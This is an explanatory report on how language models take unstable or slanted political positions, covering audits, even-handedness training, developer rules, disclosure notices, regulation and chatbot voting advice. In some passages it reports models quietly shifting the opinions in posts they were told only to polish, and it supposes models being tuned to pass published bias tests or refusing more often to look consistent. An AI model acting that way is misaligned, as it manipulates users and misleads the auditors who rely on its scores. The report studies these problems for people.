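Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied how a consistent slant could spread. They had nine models improve or draft social media posts on contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the posts' opinions, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. These shifts were largely similar across companies, so users who switch between companies may get less variety than they expect.

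The researchers then modelled a social network in which people's opinions depend partly on their starting views and partly on what they read from others. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the simplest version, the AI edits an opinion x into

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and m is the weight that the original opinion keeps. If m is 0.9, ν is 0.8 and the average opinion starts at 0.5, the first round of edits moves the average by 0.03. People then absorb some of the shift from their neighbours, and the AI edits their new posts too. If everyone gives the same weight λ to their starting view and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift is the first one multiplied by

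(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so the average opinion ends up about 0.057 higher. In simulations on real network data, with edits estimated from the models' behaviour, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial shift.

These simulations concern edited posts rather than answers to political questions, and nobody has observed a population shifting in this way. But they show why the direction of the edits matters more for public opinion than how much they vary. In the simple version, a small, steady slant accumulates, while random edits that cancel out on average produce no expected shift.

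Voting and lower temperature have two other drawbacks. They can make a slight preference look like a firm position, since a user who asks five times and gets the same answer can't tell whether the model favors that side in 60% of samples or in nearly all of them. Making answers steadier may also reduce their variety. Irpan and colleagues suggest that training a model to reproduce particular words makes its responses more uniform. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that changes that help a model predict individual people's answers can make it worse at reproducing the spread of opinion among them.

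### The case for steadier answers

Equal treatment is the most obvious argument for reducing instability. Two citizens who ask the same service the same question have a reasonable claim to the same help, and random variation in the model's answers does not justify treating them differently.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent only if its choice in one situation helps them predict its choice in a similar one. They add that its values must also fall within a range that a pluralistic society can accept. By that standard, predictability alone doesn't earn trust, because a model that took an extreme position every time would also be predictable.

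Steady answers are also easier to audit. An auditor needs about 200 runs of a question to have an 80% chance of showing that a 60–40 split isn't even, at the usual 5% significance level. If the model takes one side 98% of the time, ten runs are usually enough, because all ten will agree about 82% of the time, while an evenly split model would give ten identical answers only 0.2% of the time. Voting across runs therefore makes a model's slant easier to find, although it also increases the slant's influence.

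### Is a random answer fair to the person who gets it?

Random disagreement between a model's answers is hard to defend as a fair lottery, even though everyone who sends the same text has the same chance of each answer. A school with too few places can reasonably hold a lottery, because it can't admit everyone and the applicants know that chance will decide. But a model could give every user the arguments on both sides, and users don't know that chance picked their answer. The chances also differ in practice, because they depend on how each person words the question.

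Random disagreement mainly benefits the public as a whole. If 40% of users read the case against a policy, that case stays in circulation, and some of them may pass it on. But a user who asks once reads only one side whether or not the service uses voting, and isn't better informed when someone else reads the other side. Random disagreement therefore limits the harm from a slanted model without giving most individuals a fair account of the issue.

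The case for allowing variety in a model's output is weakest when the output decides something about a person. If a moderation tool removes one user's post about immigration but leaves an identical post by someone else, the inconsistency has no public benefit that could justify treating them differently.

### Answers that set out both sides

If every reply gives the main arguments for and against a policy and takes neither side, the model treats users equally without pushing them all in one direction. Random sampling may still change the order or choice of arguments, but it no longer changes the conclusion.

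The easiest way to get more even-handed answers is to add an instruction to the system prompt, though this may also make the answers less useful. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares replies to matching requests about subjects from opposing political sides, such as socialism and capitalism. It scores the replies on whether their tone and framing are alike and on whether they are helpful. Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised Claude models' scores for tone and lowered their scores for helpfulness by about the same amount. The models may have become more cautious about everything, which would explain both changes.

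Phan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to do well on both scores. For each training topic, they used another model to write one left-leaning and one right-leaning reply, and a judge model scored each new answer by where it fell between them. Answers near the middle received the highest reward, but they multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so answers that only hedged received little. For other training prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness.

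| Model | Matching tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

A different model judged the final results, but the training and the test used the same list of manipulation techniques, so some of the gain may come from the model learning the test. The model also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate set of paired requests Anthropic had published. None of these scores measures how often the trained model would change sides on a single policy, because they cover tone, framing and helpfulness, not which side an answer takes.

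### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim for answers that engage with a political question without promoting the model's own view. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own or refuses a political question without good reason. Under its standard, the slant of a prompt may affect the tone of the reply but not its reasoning, coverage or facts. This forbids some of the flips that loaded terms cause.

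The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, has a section headed "Seek the truth together". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two of the section's rules, which tell the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. OpenAI says in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that developers and users can override most of the document's guidelines.

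Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints on request and represent several perspectives where there is no moral or factual consensus. Anthropic also rewards certain written traits in training. One is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal, and another is that Claude should discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic then adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation in its own app, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

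The clearest evidence on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from a feature on the social network X that explains users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. The claims Grok added supported the post's side 35% of the time when the post favored abortion rights and more than half the time when it opposed them. The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. The imbalance depended on the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is slang for boldly unconventional). Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. One sentence in a system prompt can therefore tilt the answers every user of a feature receives.

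Google's Gemini behaves as if it had a similar target to Claude's. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which Gemini offered both left-leaning and right-leaning positions in more than 90% of its answers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, despite OpenAI's rules. But *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced in the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues, where only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. The Post asked about American controversies, while the Swedish researchers set 77 kinds of writing task on Swedish policies. A developer's written rule is therefore a poor guide to how its model will respond to a particular kind of request.

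### Where balance runs out

A balanced answer doesn't help when the user or the software needs a choice. Someone filling in a yes-or-no ballot may want a recommendation, and a program that accepts only "support" or "oppose" can't use an overview. A model trained to stay neutral has to take a side in these cases, and its training may have done nothing to make it choose the same side each time.

The same problem arises for an agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Suppose a town council has an agent condense 40 letters about a new bypass into a two-page briefing. The agent must leave out most of the material, and every selection favours some arguments. The council could have an official make the selection, or it could set a rule in advance, such as equal space for each side, though that would still be a political choice if 35 of the letters opposed the road. Either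 option would replace a selection that is made by chance and that residents can't see with a decision they can challenge.

A briefing meant to be even-handed may also reach its final reader as a case for one side if another model reads it first. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write neutral arguments, a second call to the model classed them as neutral only 70% of the time. The figure ranged from 31% to 92% across the nine models. The test can't show for each model whether the writing or the reading was at fault.

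People also disagree about what counts as balanced. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique. A reader who saw only one of these replies might find it reasonable. Whether the difference is unfair depends on whether the two requests are equivalent, which is itself a political question. When Anthropic had people judge whether pairs of replies were even-handed, they agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a judge, sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

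Reticence also favors some political outlooks over others. An essay in the American law and security publication Lawfare traces the approach in Claude's constitution to the liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with very different beliefs could share. Someone who thinks a moral truth should guide public life may see a balanced overview of abortion as a concession to the other side.

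The midpoint between two parties is also not necessarily what most people want. If 80% of the public supports a policy, an answer halfway between its supporters and opponents gives the opponents more weight than their share of the public. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could instead aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates and recommends policy. In the version they cite, language models play the citizens, so the assembly's conclusions could depend on wording and chance, like the answers they are meant to correct.

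## Telling users and the public about the instability

Some flips will remain even if a deployer lowers the temperature, takes votes over several runs and asks for balanced answers. The deployer can at least tell people about them, for example by showing users a notice beside political answers and giving buyers and auditors the flip rates for each issue. A developer that publishes a political score for its model could also report the wordings, settings, model version and number of runs that produced it.

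### A notice beside the answer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each display a line at the bottom of the screen warning that the AI "can make mistakes" (Harrison, 2025). The warning helps with a wrong date or an invented quotation, because the reader can look those up. But someone who reads a model's case for a congestion charge can check every fact in it and still not learn that the model often argues against one.

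A more specific notice might read: "We tested this question in ten wordings. One in four pairs of replies took opposite sides." The deployer can write this only for questions it has tested, such as the measures on a ballot. For any other question, the service would have to generate extra replies while the user waits. Even five matching replies would be weak evidence of a steady position, so a "consistent answer" label based on them would sometimes appear on questions where the model takes each side about half the time. If all five replies used the user's own wording, they also wouldn't show whether rewording the question changes the model's position.

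The service could instead show the user two replies that disagree, so the user sees the arguments as well as the disagreement. It would also need to state how often the model gives each reply. Otherwise, a reply that appears only once in 20 runs would make the model look far less consistent than it is.

### Figures for auditors and buyers

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues argue that a political evaluation should measure a model's default stance and also how far, and in which direction, that stance moves across plausible conversations. The table shows what a short report of this kind might contain for an invented model. The tester asked the model about each issue in ten neutral wordings and in five pairs of prompts with opposing loaded terms, running each prompt 20 times. The last column shows the results when the model could only choose "support" or "oppose".

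| Issue | Neutral replies and refusals | Flip rate, same wording | Flip rate, different neutral wordings | Flip rate, opposing loaded terms | Flip rate, different neutral wordings, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination certificates | 10% | 12% | 25% | 34% | 27% |
| Higher fuel tax | 5% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| New bypass | 20% | 30% | 31% | 32% | 48% |
| Legal abortion | 94% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 41% |

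The average flip rate between neutral wordings is about 15%, but that figure doesn't describe any of the four issues. On the bypass, the model is close to evenly split, so it flips almost as often when the tester repeats a question as when the tester rewords it. On vaccination certificates, the wording matters much more. On abortion, the model looks very steady, but only because it seldom takes a side, which would be a problem for a company that wants to use it in a program that accepts only yes or no.

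The tester would also have to publish the exact prompts, the model version, the date, the temperature, the system prompt, whether reasoning was on, and which stance judge was used. The judge matters because in POLI-SHIFT the choice of judge alone could more than double the flip rate. A real report would give an interval for each figure and add a test with users who state their politics.

This would not cost much. The invented test takes 600 replies per issue, or 60,000 for 100 issues. Cen and colleagues requested about that many from each model in five rounds of their election survey.

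The figures apply only to the system the tester ran, so a newspaper that adds its own instructions to a model needs its own table, even if the developer has published one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation comes close to a rewording test. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each written from different political perspectives. On the border, the mildly conservative question asks about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, while the strongly liberal one asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". Because these questions ask about different things, a model can answer them differently without changing its position.

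OpenAI had a model score each reply for bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the replies' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The score measures how biased a reply is, not which side it favours, so a model that always leans left could get the same score as one that leans towards whoever is asking, although only the second would flip. OpenAI gives results by type of prompt and type of bias, but no flip rate or figures for repeated runs.

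OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political replies must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. If ChatGPT had the same mix, and every biased reply came from a conversation about elections, 0.01% of all replies would be about 2% of the replies on elections.

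Anthropic's evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as similar, which is sensible because its main grader and GPT-5 disagreed in grading about 8% of individual pairs. Test conditions also differed, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

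A model can score high on this test even if it often changes its position. The graders look for similar depth, engagement and evidence in the two replies. A model that writes equally good essays for and against a wealth tax deserves full marks, since the users asked for those essays. But if a conservative and a liberal each ask for the model's opinion and it agrees with both at equal length, it could also score well.

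Anthropic warns that repeat results may fall somewhat outside the reported confidence intervals but does not say how far. It has published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone with access to the models can repeat the test and find out.

The same evaluation appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The card also covers the model with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. It gives no results from repeating or rewording political questions.

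An average of 98.3% is little guide to any particular issue. If each pair either passes or fails, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The test has 150 topics with an average of nine pairs each, so the model could have failed every pair on two topics and still reached that score. Results by topic would show whether the failures were concentrated like this, and Anthropic already has the data.

Anthropic already uses repeated testing for other purposes. In the card's section on model welfare, it reports that Mythos 5.1's ratings of its own circumstances were highly consistent across repeated interviews. For its update on election safeguards, it wrote more than 200 election prompts in three variations each, to check whether the model searched the web rather than which side it took.

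### Checking a claim of neutrality from outside

Publishing the test prompts lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it also lets the developer train its model on them. A company could teach a model to give steady answers to the ten published wordings of each question while its answers to other wordings remain as unstable as before. An auditor can guard against this by publishing some wordings and keeping others secret until after the test.

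Developers could also lower a flip rate by making the model refuse more often, without making it more consistent when it takes a side. The invented table therefore has a column for refusals and neutral replies.

Indirect questions can expose inconsistency behind a refusal. In 2024, many models refused to predict the winner of the US presidential election. Cen and colleagues therefore asked the models how all voters, Harris voters and Trump voters would answer exit-poll questions. If only these two candidates are running, the prediction for all voters has to be an average of the predictions for the two groups, weighted by their size. Harris's implied share of the vote is then

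share = (all voters − Trump voters) ÷ (Harris voters − Trump voters)

Suppose a model predicts that 57% of all voters, 80% of Harris voters and 30% of Trump voters will say they want stricter gun laws. Harris's implied share of the vote is (57 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 54%. If the model also predicts that 62% of all voters, 35% of Harris voters and 85% of Trump voters will call the economy poor, her implied share is 46%. These numbers are invented, but the researchers found the same kind of contradiction in real models, whose predictions implied a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others.

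Their survey used fixed questions, so they could compare models and dates cleanly. They acknowledge that this kept them from adapting the questions to search for a model's worst behaviour. An auditor looking for the least stable issues needs both a fixed set of questions for comparison and the freedom to follow up on odd answers.

### What the rules require

The most direct US rule on language models' political answers is an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits the models that federal agencies may buy. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order demands freedom from political bias, but its definition of bias favours the government's own position on contentious issues such as diversity programmes. Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's decision to promote its neutrality with the administration's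 campaign against "woke AI". Companies therefore have a commercial reason to publish flattering scores.

The order sets out two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Neither principle mentions answers that change between runs or wordings. A model that takes opposite sides at random arguably complies with the second, because nobody built in either side on purpose. If a loaded term makes the model switch sides, the vendor could reply that the user prompted it.

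The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It tells agencies to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card, along with a way for users to report answers that break the order's principles. A system card that contains only average scores would meet that request. An agency that cares about stability could also, for example, set a maximum flip rate on questions it chooses.

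The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty doesn't include telling them how reliable a particular answer is. The act classes systems intended to influence the result of an election or the way people vote as high-risk, and requires such systems to be consistently accurate and robust. A regulator might apply this requirement to voting advice that changes when a voter rephrases a question, but the act doesn't mention such changes or set a limit on them. A general-purpose assistant may also fall outside the high-risk category, because its provider can argue that it was not intended for voting advice.

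Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. Unstable political answers could count as such a risk, but the law does not mention them.

### Advice on how to vote

Few people ask a chatbot outright how to vote. In Anthropic's sample, such requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. The company saw political use rise as the November 2026 midterms approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

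Most of these users wanted information. But in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or choosing. Voters usually know least about these contests, so they are less able to tell that the model could have recommended a different choice.

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and compared their recommendations with those of established Dutch voting advice tools. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of two parties first, either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The chatbots almost never recommended some other parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties' positions.

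These figures are evidence of consistent error more than of instability. A chatbot that sent every left-wing voter to the same party would be completely consistent and often wrong. The percentages count which parties came first across many different voters, so they don't measure how often the same voter would get a different party after repeating or rewording the request.

Even a small error rate can make a chatbot's voting advice unstable. Suppose a voter agrees with party A on 21 of 30 statements and with party B on 20. A chatbot knows the voter's views but misjudges each party's position on 5% of the statements, at random and independently in each run. It will rank party B first in about 19% of runs and call a tie in another 21%. A notice that the chatbot is "95% accurate on party positions" would be true but would give the voter little idea of how often the ranking changes.

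Which party best matches a voter's views has a correct answer once the voter has chosen the statements and their importance, unlike whether a policy is good. An ordinary program can look up the parties' published positions, count the matches, and return the same result every time. A chatbot can run that program and explain the result, so there is little excuse for offering unstable matches with a warning attached. The choice of statements still influences which party matches best, as it does in any voting advice tool, but voters and journalists can inspect a fixed list.

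### Do people act on notices?

Experiments outside politics suggest that a notice can work if it is specific and appears in the answer. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still relied on some of the tool's wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. So the wording of a notice also matters, and a faint line at the bottom of the screen probably does less than either phrase.

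Another 2024 experiment, by Lee, Son and colleagues, is closer to showing users two replies that disagree. In it, 252 people read one or more AI-written passages responding to a factual question. When the passages were inconsistent, readers thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The gain in understanding was clearest with two passages and smaller with three.

Both experiments used questions with correct answers, so participants who became more cautious could also become more accurate. On a contested question, researchers can't measure whether caution improves accuracy. It would be better to measure whether people can state the arguments for both sides afterwards, or whether their own views still depend on which reply they read first.

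A notice that answers vary may also lead people with political questions to keep asking until the model agrees with them, which people with medical questions wouldn't do. If a model supports a policy in 70% of runs and opposes it in the rest, a user who wants to hear opposition has a 66% chance of getting it within three attempts. The notice would then help people collect support for what they already believe. Showing both replies at once, with how often each occurs, gives users less reason to ask again.

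If a service puts a notice only on answers it has tested and found unstable, users may assume that all its other answers are stable, including those to questions nobody has tested. A "not tested" label would avoid this, but it would appear on most answers, and people would soon stop reading it.

### When a notice is enough

A notice can be enough when the people who read it make the decision themselves and have time to look further. A student preparing for a debate on fuel taxes loses little if the model argues for one side today and the other tomorrow, as long as she knows that it does. She would be worse off if the model were forced to take a single side.

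Warning the user is not enough when the consequences fall on someone else. A warning on a moderator's screen, for example, does not help the person whose post an inconsistent tool removed. Similarly, a councillor who reads the final version of a briefing may never see the warning that came with the first draft, and a program that reads only "support" or "oppose" will discard any warning.

A notice alone is also a poor response to flips caused by the order of the options. Knowing that "oppose" came last in the list doesn't help the user, and the deployer can balance the orders itself without choosing a political side.

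Reducing the instability can make disclosure more necessary for ordinary questions about contested policies. If a deployer gives the majority answer from many runs, no one else can tell how evenly the runs were split unless the deployer publishes that figure.
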